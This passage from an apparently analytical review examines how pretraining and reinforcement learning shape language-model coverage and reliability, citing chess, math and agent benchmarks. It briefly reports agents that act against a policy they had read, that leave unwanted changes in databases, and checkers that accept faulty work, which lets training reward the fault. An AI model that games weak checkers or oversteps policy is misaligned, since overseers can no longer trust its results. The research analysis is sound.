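Each chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could measure how reinforcement learning changed the probability of each move. For each puzzle, they sampled 128 lines of reasoning and averaged the probabilities that the model then gave to each move.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often brought a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These two effects partly cancel out, which would explain why pass@16 hardly changed.

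Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before training, but they count any move with a starting probability below 5% as tail discovery. A move just under 5% has a 34% chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight rollouts and a 99.9% chance in 128 attempts, so GRPO would find it easily. Finding a move with a probability of 0.001% would be much more surprising. Because the category includes both, it can't show that reinforcement learning went beyond the starting model's coverage.

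A puzzle's whole solution can be much rarer than any one of its moves. Ranking the correct move in the top three also isn't enough to make a model reliable, since it may still choose a wrong move most of the time when the correct one is third.

These comparisons started from the fine-tuned model, which matters for the premise that pretraining limits what post-training can reach. On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread that probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely, though a different wrong move also kept a substantial share. Fine-tuning seems to have made the correct move easier for reinforcement learning to find.

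The experiment rules out one simple account of reinforcement learning, in which training raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results. That would make likely moves more likely without changing how the moves rank. In the model Shen and colleagues examined, this rule explained only 56% of the variation in the log-probabilities after 750 steps. Training can therefore reorder a model's answers even when its coverage barely changes.

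### The same pattern in mathematics

Chess has exact rules and a tiny vocabulary, so Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a mathematical web corpus, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same kind of reinforcement learning.

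Similarly, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss had higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. But all 14 checkpoints came from one pretraining run, in which the loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of lower loss and more data. It also used only one model size, so it can't test the effect of parameter count.

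### Reinforcement learning after four billion tokens

Reinforcement learning can improve a model even early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems when given eight worked examples in the prompt. After reinforcement learning from that checkpoint, it solved about 18% without any examples. A common rule of thumb for a model of this size is about 20 billion tokens of pretraining.

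This is consistent with the signal premise, because even the early checkpoint had some coverage. Bansal and colleagues used groups of 32 rollouts. If every training problem had a 2% success rate, a group of that size would have a 48% chance of containing a correct answer.

The 18% figure comes from successful runs. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs with the same settings but a different random seed failed to improve. In one pair of runs at 4 billion tokens, the training rewards looked almost identical, but one model improved substantially on the GSM8K test while the other hardly improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. The failed run's reward on held-out problems reached only 10%, which came from partial credit for writing answers in the right format.

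From about 10 billion pretraining tokens, the problem with seeds disappeared, and direct reinforcement learning matched the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model had never seen a worked solution during post-training. More pretraining therefore made learning more dependable and raised the final score. Across checkpoints, a base model with a higher pass@k generally ended with a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning, so a developer could decide when to start reinforcement learning with a sampling test that takes little compute.

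Using more rollouts per prompt did not substitute for more pretraining. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 rollouts per prompt with 64 on a separate set of problems that the base model solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Both settings led to similar final accuracy, but 5 rollouts generally needed less compute. More rollouts per prompt did help in the *BroRL* experiment, but that model had already trained for thousands of steps, so slow progress may have had quite different causes in the two studies.

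### Data composition against model size

On MATH's competition problems, direct reinforcement learning worked less well and trailed the usual sequence throughout pretraining. To improve this, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens. They also pretrained the 1-billion-parameter model again with about 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning.

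The larger model was more accurate both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller model did. The extra mathematics data substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning and narrowed the gap between direct reinforcement learning and the usual sequence.

Training a model four times as large on the same data takes about four times the compute, while adding 10 billion tokens to 50 billion takes only 20% more. If pretraining compute alone determined the gains from reinforcement learning, the larger model should have gained more. It did not, so the content of the pretraining data mattered more here than the amount of compute.

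The comparison is imperfect. The original mixture was about 20% mathematics, so the extra data roughly doubled the mathematics the model saw, and about a tenth of it was worked solutions in the style of the MATH benchmark. A developer would want targeted data like this, but it only helps with tasks for which such data exists. An airline that wants a more reliable booking agent would need similar data for bookings.

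The results in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* are more favourable to size. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that larger models learned faster from the same data. They describe the failure rate F as a power law in reinforcement learning compute C:

log F = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

where E(N) sets the level for a model with N parameters and k(N) sets how fast it learns. The learning rate follows

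k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

so a model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum rate, and making an already large model larger brings little further benefit. In their data, the benefit shrank noticeably above 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study measures improvement. Bansal and colleagues count percentage points, while *Scaling Behaviors* measures the proportional fall in failures. Suppose one model rises from 20% to 40% and another from 50% to 70%. Both gain 20 points, but the first loses a quarter of its failures and the second loses 40%. In nines, the second model gains nearly twice as much. A larger model's reliability may therefore be improving faster even when its gain in points is the same.

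Developers can also change a model's training data through mid-training, without restarting pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared models with and without 100 billion tokens of mid-training. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the mid-trained model solved 63.2% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the other solved 61.2%. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the scores were 63.0% and 60.4%.

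Coverage showed a larger difference on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Over those 20 steps, pass@8 fell from 46.1% to 39.3% for the model without mid-training but rose from 44.9% to 46.1% for the mid-trained model. The researchers say that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain from reinforcement learning, so the test shows only that an advantage from mid-training can persist through the start of training with reinforcement learning.

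### Sharpening after fine-tuning

The order of training stages also affected coverage. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned the model first, pass@32 rose sharply during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that sharpening results largely from the earlier fine-tuning.

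That conclusion is too broad, because Yue and colleagues found sharpening in mathematics runs without any earlier fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, too few to show many of the crossings in Yue and colleagues' runs. The early checkpoints solved few problems in 32 attempts, so their coverage had much more room to grow than a fully pretrained model's does.

Fine-tuning on varied examples added a lot of coverage. With about 23 worked solutions per problem instead of one, the fine-tuned model beat direct reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32. Following that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 but lowered pass@32. For a product that gets only one attempt, that loss may be worth accepting.

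Bansal and colleagues also combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by averaging their updates at every step. Among methods that used one worked solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint they tested. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone. So even with the same pretraining, the method with the best coverage did not give the most reliable first answer.

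### Ceilings that move with the recipe

Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs were too short to show where progress would stop. A longer run usually follows an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe it as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting success rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. A is the ceiling, the success rate that the model would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning.

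Shen and colleagues did have enough data to estimate the ceiling A for their smallest chess model, which has 20 million parameters. Across ten checkpoints of this model, A ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss. Since the later training followed the same recipe for every checkpoint, this is fairly direct evidence that pretraining can raise the level at which reinforcement learning stops helping. Even the highest ceiling, however, is less than 0.3 nines.

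Khatri and colleagues instead kept pretraining fixed and tested many recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model. Changing the loss function, which determines how rewards turn into updates, raised the ceiling substantially, and larger batches also raised it. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, or from 0.32 nines to 0.41. Repeated runs of their final recipe differed by only about 2 points.

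Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best settings, undoing any one of them barely changed the ceiling. Further changes to a good recipe may therefore help less, and the base model may then matter more. But a developer who sees progress level off can't tell from the curve alone whether pretraining or the recipe is the cause.

### Percentage points and nines

Most of these studies measure success rates between about 10% and 60%, well short of one nine (90%). The largest Qwen2.5 model in *Scaling Behaviors* reached about 59% on held-out mathematics problems, or 0.39 nines. The largest Llama model reached about 50%.

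In this middle range, quite different curves can fit the same data. Suppose a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes a model from 40% to 50%. The table shows how much more compute the model would then need under each of the three kinds of curve these researchers use.

| Assumed curve | To reach 90% | To reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises by 10 points per tenfold increase | 10,000 times | about 80,000 times |
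| Failures fall by a sixth per tenfold increase | about 10⁹ times | about 10²¹ times |
| S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 61% | never | never |

Shen and colleagues treat their straight line as an approximation to part of an S-shaped curve. They don't suggest extending it this far, since it would eventually predict success rates above 100%. The power law in *Scaling Behaviors* is the only one of the three that adds nines of reliability at a steady rate. Its input variable is reinforcement learning compute, and pretraining enters only through the choice of model.

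Prediction error is another obstacle. An error of 1.9 percentage points is small when a model succeeds 30% of the time, but at a predicted success rate of 97% it would allow anything from 95.1% to 98.9%, or from 1.3 nines to almost two. To predict the third nine, the formula would have to be accurate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. The test would also need many more problems, because each of the 554 puzzles behind the joint law counts for 0.18 percentage points.

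These experiments give good evidence that pretraining affects both the level a model reaches and how fast reinforcement learning improves it. They did not measure how many nines of reliability a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds. Extending their results to the third or fourth nine requires assuming that the same relationships hold where failures are a hundred or a thousand times rarer, and that the training data, the recipe or the task doesn't stop the failure rate from falling that far.

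### A model with half a nine per tenfold increase

Theory can address questions that these experiments can't, but it requires much simpler models. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) reduces each stage of training to a problem that can be analysed mathematically. Pretraining uses unlabelled data to learn which directions in the data carry useful information. The later stages learn to make a series of yes-or-no decisions using only those directions. Supervised fine-tuning provides a label for each decision, while reinforcement learning provides a reward only if every decision in the series is right.

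With limited data, pretraining finds the useful directions imperfectly, and the later stages can't recover what it missed. For large datasets, the lowest possible error per decision is approximately

error = c / √α

where α is the number of pretraining examples divided by the number of dimensions in the data, and c depends on how easily the useful information can be told apart from noise. With the settings that Patel and colleagues used for most of their results, c is about 0.032. An α of 10 then allows an error of 1%, and an α of 1,000 allows 0.1%.

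Each additional nine of reliability therefore takes 100 times as much pretraining data, so a tenfold increase adds half a nine. Errors after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning stayed above this minimum but fell at the same rate. The coverage theorem gives a similar figure for models with far more parameters than examples.

This is the steady pace that the ceiling argument relies on, but measured against data rather than compute. Developers of language models usually increase parameters and data at roughly the same rate, so ten times the compute means only about three times the data. At half a nine per tenfold increase in data, each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about 10,000 times the compute, compared with 2,000 times in the made-up example at the start.

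However, the model's ceiling comes from an assumption. Patel and colleagues freeze what pretraining has learned, so later training can never find a useful direction that pretraining missed. Real post-training can change all of a network's weights. Their result shows how pretraining data could limit post-training if this assumption were true, but it gives no independent reason to believe the assumption.

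The model's predictions also differ from the chess results on how to divide compute. Pretraining takes the largest share in both, but in the model the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget and then falls, while Shen and colleagues found only a rise. Their budgets may have been too small to show the fall, or chess may work differently.

Even in this model, more pretraining can't make up for bad labels. In the version that leaves the size of the weights free, supervised fine-tuning with a fraction ε of wrong labels approaches an error of

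arccos(1 − 2ε) / π

as pretraining data grows. If 5% of the labels are wrong, that is about 14% per decision, or less than one nine. Reinforcement learning avoids this floor in the model only because its checker never makes a mistake.

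## Agents that can do a task but not every time

Most of the experiments so far used problems with one written answer. An agent works through many steps with tools that change files or records, so one bad step can make it fail a task it can do. Researchers have run agents on the same tasks many times, which separates the tasks an agent never completes from those it completes only sometimes.

### Twenty runs of 507 office tasks

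*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as refunding part of an order or giving an employee access to an application. The tasks are set in five invented companies, each with its own database, tools and written policy. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, played by a small language model, who reveals some facts only when asked. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one correct final state, and the run fails if any change is wrong, missing or unnecessary. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task, and the table covers five of those models.

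| Model | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved all 20 times | Share of failures on never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79.1%) | 241 (47.5%) | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91.1%) | 128 (25.2%) | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71.0%) | 231 (45.6%) | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (93.9%) | 68 (13.4%) | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 (89.3%) | 38 (7.5%) | 22% |

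Kimi-K3, an open model, solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved few of them every time. It solved 13.4% of tasks in all 20 runs, as the table shows. Li and colleagues report a higher pass^20 of 17.60% because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved in 19 of 20 runs counts as 0.95^20, or 36%, of a success. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, matches the share of tasks it solved in all 20 runs. Even 20 successes in a row are limited evidence of reliability, since an agent with an 86% success rate would achieve that about 5% of the time.

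GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average but fail in different ways. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures came on tasks it never solved, which is roughly what we would expect if pretraining coverage limited its reliability. Kimi-K3 mostly failed on tasks it solved in other runs, so something else is limiting it. GPT-6 Astra's failures don't prove a lack of coverage, though, because each task accepts only one final state, and a model that misreads a policy the same way every time will fail all 20 runs.

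These results measure coverage that training has not yet turned into reliability. If further training made Kimi-K3 succeed every time on the tasks it has solved at least once, its average would rise from 57.4% to 93.9%, or from 0.37 nines to 1.2, without any new coverage. Yue and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics between a trained model's pass@1 and its base model's pass@256. The agent results don't measure any base model's ceiling, because they come from models that have finished post-training, which may have added or removed coverage.

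Programming agents are inconsistent too. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 284 tasks that involve explaining, testing or reorganising existing code. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool, succeeded in 43.5% of attempts but solved only 29.2% of the tasks in all three attempts.

Li and colleagues sorted failed runs on the office tasks by their visible errors. Averaged over 14 models, about 80% contained a tool error, a refused action or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. They checked for these first, so some of those runs had other faults as well. In one run, a bank employee with read-only access asked for permission to make changes. The agent looked up the policy, which requires such an upgrade to be treated as a new access request, and then tried to grant the access directly. The tool rejected this because the employee already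 had access, and the agent never recovered, though it had already read the relevant rule.

### Too few failures to learn from

Why doesn't more training fix these failures? While a model still fails often, it may. But near certainty, few groups contain the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains at least one failure is

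1 − p^G

The table applies this to groups of eight.

| Success rate | Groups with a failure | Rollouts needed per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 7.7% | about 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.08% | about 10,000 |

When one attempt fails and seven succeed, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65, which is a strong training signal. But these failures become about ten times rarer with each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%.

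Finding failures in agent runs takes a lot of compute. In the retail tasks, Qwen3.8-27B processed about 280,000 tokens per run, much of it earlier context that it reprocessed at every turn. At a 99.9% success rate, finding one useful group would take about 280 million tokens.

Training recipes often avoid this problem by leaving out easy tasks. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on separate tasks of the same kind, which raised its average on the benchmark from 51.7% to 60.8%. Before training, they estimated the model's success rate on each candidate task and dropped those it seemed to solve less than 8% of the time or at least 90% of the time. During training, they replaced any group whose rewards were all equal. These choices are sensible for a model that succeeds half the time, but once a model reached 90% success on every task, the filter would leave it nothing to train on.

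### Mistakes in the checker

A checker that sometimes makes mistakes limits how much reliability anyone can measure. Let r be the agent's true success rate, e the share of correct runs that the checker rejects, and f the share of incorrect runs that it accepts. The measured failure rate is then

(1 − r)(1 − f) + r·e

Suppose the checker accepts no bad runs but rejects 1% of good ones. An agent with a true success rate of 99.9% would have a measured failure rate of 1.1%, and one at 99.99% would have 1.01%. In nines, they would score 1.96 and 2.00, so a tenfold drop in the true failure rate would barely show in the measurements.

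The same checker would also damage training. At a true success rate of 99.9%, about ten of every eleven failures it reported would be correct runs. GRPO would then mostly make good behaviour less likely.

Real checkers can be much worse than this. An audit of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used only the other 26 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and the models' accuracy rose substantially.

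Thinkingbox has a smaller problem of this kind, because it counts a run as a failure if the run ends in a failed connection to the model. If 1% of runs ended that way, even a flawless agent would complete 82% of the tasks in all 20 runs. The simulated user can also mislead the agent. Two language models reviewed 19,390 of its messages and marked 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers checked some of the marked messages and agreed with the marking in about half of them.

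Accepting bad work causes a different problem, since training then rewards the fault. In *SWE Atlas*, the models would pass 60% to 80% of the reorganising tasks if they only had to keep the software's tests passing. They scored much lower on a stricter checklist that also covered leftover code and incomplete changes. Of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, 81% ended cleanly after the agent had changed at least one record. A checker that tested only for a clean ending and a changed record would have accepted all of these runs.

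### Conditions missing from training

A deployed agent also encounters wordings, data formats and faults that its training did not include. Suppose it succeeds 99.9% of the time under familiar conditions, but 5% of requests arrive in an unfamiliar form on which it succeeds 90% of the time. Its overall success rate is then 99.4%, or 2.2 nines instead of three.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on the 26 airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, artificial tool faults and changed data formats. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy despite the faults and format changes. Rewording the instructions considerably reduced the accuracy of some models, even when the meaning stayed the same, as with "cancel my subscription" and "end my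 plan".

Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than the study's overall reliability score, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. But that score is not a success rate. It averages robustness to changed conditions, the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, and a measure of consistency that partly depends on whether repeated runs have the same outcome. For a task with success rate p, that part is

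(2p − 1)²

so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. If it improves until it succeeds 70% of the time, its consistency drops to 0.16. Some of the lag may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks that they used to fail every time. This could also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The study shows that accurate agents can remain inconsistent, but it doesn't show that progress in nines has stalled.

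Rare failures in training, faulty checkers and unfamiliar conditions can make an agent fail on a task it can do. More pretraining might make some of these failures less common, but a lack of pretraining coverage does not explain them.

### Varying attempts and interaction separately

Reinforcement learning may only make agents more consistent, or it may also extend what they can do. Ordinary pass@k varies the number of attempts but not how much an agent may do in each one. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of tool interaction.

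Zhai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a simple search tool and tested it on three sets of 100 questions. One set contained comparison questions, which need two separate searches. Another contained bridge questions, such as one about the nationality of a film's director, which are meant to need a second search that depends on the first. The third contained mathematics problems, which the model tried without the tool. They trained one version of the model with GRPO on 200 search questions and fine-tuned another on worked examples for the same 200. The table gives the number of questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

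| Questions | Before training | After GRPO | Gained / lost with GRPO | After fine-tuning | pass@1 before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 | 42.5% → 43.3% |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 | 18.6% → 27.8% |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 | 36.3% → 33.5% |

On bridge questions, GRPO raised coverage slightly but lowered single-attempt success, the reverse of sharpening. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. The evidence is thin, because a split at least as uneven as the observed five to one would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This result is more persuasive, though it comes from one model and one short training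 run.

The number of search rounds also mattered less than the design implies. With only one search per attempt, the untrained model still solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions within 64 attempts, so many of these questions evidently didn't require a chain of searches. Allowing a second search raised the total to 76, and allowing five raised it to 77.

Zhai and colleagues found that the trained model mostly searched as before but made better use of what it found. In the five bridge questions it newly solved, the original model had found the linking fact but failed to use it properly in a second search. They describe the change as a reweighting of strategies the model already had. This fits the idea that training can make a rare combination of existing skills common enough to sample.

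Imitation does not always add coverage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model produced about 15 different search sequences per 64 attempts on bridge questions, down from 40 before training. The worked examples it learned from all followed one fixed pattern, whereas the distilled model that gained coverage in the Tsinghua experiment had learned from a strong model's full solutions.

### Better recovery, not better steps

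*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* uses the same measure on longer tasks and finds larger gains. The table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO, with a quarter of the usual number of turns and with the full number. The last two columns show a variant called BudgetMix, which sets a random turn limit for each group of training rollouts.

| Task (maximum turns) | Before, ¼ of turns | GRPO, ¼ | Before, all turns | GRPO, all | BudgetMix, ¼ | BudgetMix, all |
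|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 37.6% | 73.5% |
| Programming (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 38.1% | 61.2% |
| Function calls (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 8.5% | 30.8% |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 28.9% | 47.5% |

The GRPO-trained model led on every task when it had all its turns, but with a quarter of them it had no advantage and sometimes did worse than before training.

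To find out why, the researchers put both versions of the model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, it chose better about two-thirds of the time. After such a mistake, it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which uses up turns.

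Agents can become much more reliable by getting better at recovering from mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its steps. If any mistake makes the task fail, it completes a 20-step task 67% of the time. If it can repair nine mistakes in ten, it completes the task 96% of the time, which adds almost a full nine of reliability even though its error rate per step is the same. But recovery doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong person. In Thinkingbox, 43% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined left an unwanted extra change in the database.

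BudgetMix improved results under tight limits without losing the gains at full length. The researchers argue that a short limit leaves less room for retries, so the model has to make better early decisions. BudgetMix may also ease the shortage of failures when the model already succeeds almost every time, because runs that succeed only after several retries will fail under a shorter limit.

The researchers also offer an explanation for the wider coverage. The trained model's individual actions were fairly ordinary for the original model, but on command-line tasks the log-probability of its successful runs was on average 228 nats higher under the trained model than under the original. This explanation is plausible because small differences in probability at each step multiply over a long run. But the figure is for the exact text of each run, while coverage depends on the combined probability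 of all the runs that would succeed.

### How far tool use differs from static reasoning

Both studies contrast their results with Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning narrows coverage in mathematics, but neither comparison is direct. Zhai and colleagues did not train on mathematics, so their unchanged mathematics score shows only that training with a search tool did not affect it. The multi-turn results at different turn limits use eight attempts, while many of the crossings in mathematics appeared only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

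Tool use also doesn't guarantee that post-training will expand the set of tasks a model can solve. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after the Thinkingbox training described above. The trained model's average success rate was 9 percentage points higher, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and at pass@20 the two were almost equal. Its observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. It solved 19 of the 54 tasks that the starting model had never solved, but since total coverage barely changed, it must have stopped solving about as many others.

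Long tasks may simply offer more room for expansion, because an agent can handle every step and still rarely finish the whole task. Experiments with nested functions suggest that this would also apply to long mathematical problems. The share of tasks the starting model can already solve matters too. In Thinkingbox, the starting model solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, while Qwen3-4B solved only about a third of the database tasks in eight runs.

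### What pass@k can predict

Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" how well a model can perform after training. They give no experiment to support this, but they are right that pass@k sets no strict bound. On one family of Manufactoria problems, a model went from no successes to almost perfect results after training.

Milletarì and Kundu go too far in claiming that pass@k has no predictive value. Success rates before reinforcement learning helped predict the results afterwards for Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints and in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' locked-chest puzzles. Even in Milletarì and Kundu's own comparison, pass@20 before training was a good predictor of pass@20 afterwards.

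Pass@k was a poor guide to the average success rate, which reached only 60.8% when coverage was 89%. It seems useful for judging whether training with a sparse reward is likely to get started, and roughly which tasks it can work on, but it is a weak indicator of how consistent the trained agent will be. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a developer would need about 3,000 independent runs without a single failure, and a checker reliable enough to judge them all.

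## Whether pretraining has set the pace at the frontier

If pretraining sets the pace, a developer that kept the same base model for a year or two should soon see its products stop becoming more reliable. OpenAI may have unintentionally come close to testing this between 2024 and 2025.

### Eighteen months on one base model

Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI had built its recent flagship models, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, on a single base model, GPT-4o. They credited 18 months of gains entirely to post-training and larger amounts of reinforcement learning.

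OpenAI has never confirmed this, according to *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, a Chinese financial news report from Wallstreetcn. Other evidence is thin. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental step from GPT-5, with no change in architecture that mattered for the risks it assesses. This is consistent with the two models sharing a base, but also with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max having a new base of the same design. However, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) counts GPT-5 among several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Both accounts could be true if much of the extra compute went into reinforcement learning, or if GPT-4o took more compute than GPT-4.

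If the SemiAnalysis report is right, OpenAI's models improved for eighteen months on a fixed base. GPT-4o's coverage was then not what limited its successors, and pretraining did not set the pace at OpenAI in that period. The ceiling could still exist, because GPT-4o may have had a lot of coverage that nobody had yet turned into reliable answers.

Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google, by contrast, used less than 5% as much compute for post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pretraining it. They also say that Google, Anthropic and xAI all gained significantly from larger pretraining runs. So even if OpenAI made progress without a new base model, its competitors' progress depended partly on new base models.

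### What "the same base" can hide

The word "alone" doesn't fit Kourabi and Patel's account, because they also report that OpenAI collects data from its various training programmes and feeds it back into mid-training. Mid-training can add coverage, so if OpenAI trained GPT-4o's weights further on a year's worth of new solutions, the result would count as a different base in the ceiling argument, even if OpenAI never restarted pretraining.

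Distillation could also hide a larger pretraining run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a newly pretrained model, during the same period. It could have trained its other models on solutions generated by GPT-4.5, though this is only a possibility. GPT-5 was also a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them, so it may not have had a single base model.

Some of the gains also came from longer reasoning. From o1 onwards, OpenAI's models used more compute on each answer. They learned to use it through reinforcement learning, but comparing finished products can't separate the effect of better training from that of longer reasoning.

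### Reliability while the base stood still

METR's time horizons are the best-known record of progress in this period. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model can work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. It normally runs each model six times per task, then fits a curve relating success to task length.

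Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are numbers fitted for each model. The horizon at any success rate q is the value of t at which p equals q, so the same curve gives the 50% and 80% horizons.

The table shows METR's estimates, with 95% confidence intervals for the later models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5, which METR measured on an earlier set of tasks, come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the others.

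| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
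| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

SemiAnalysis reports that o3 and GPT-5.2 share a base model. From o3 to GPT-5.2, the 50% horizon grew almost fourfold and the 80% horizon more than threefold. On a 20-minute task, the fitted curves imply that success rose from 80% to about 91%, or from 0.7 nines to almost 1.1. If the report is right, reliability improved without a new base model.

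The size of that gain is uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. The rise in the 80% horizon from 20 to 25 minutes may therefore reflect very little improvement, while the later rise to 66 minutes probably reflects more. A METR researcher wrote in January 2026 that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were getting worse.

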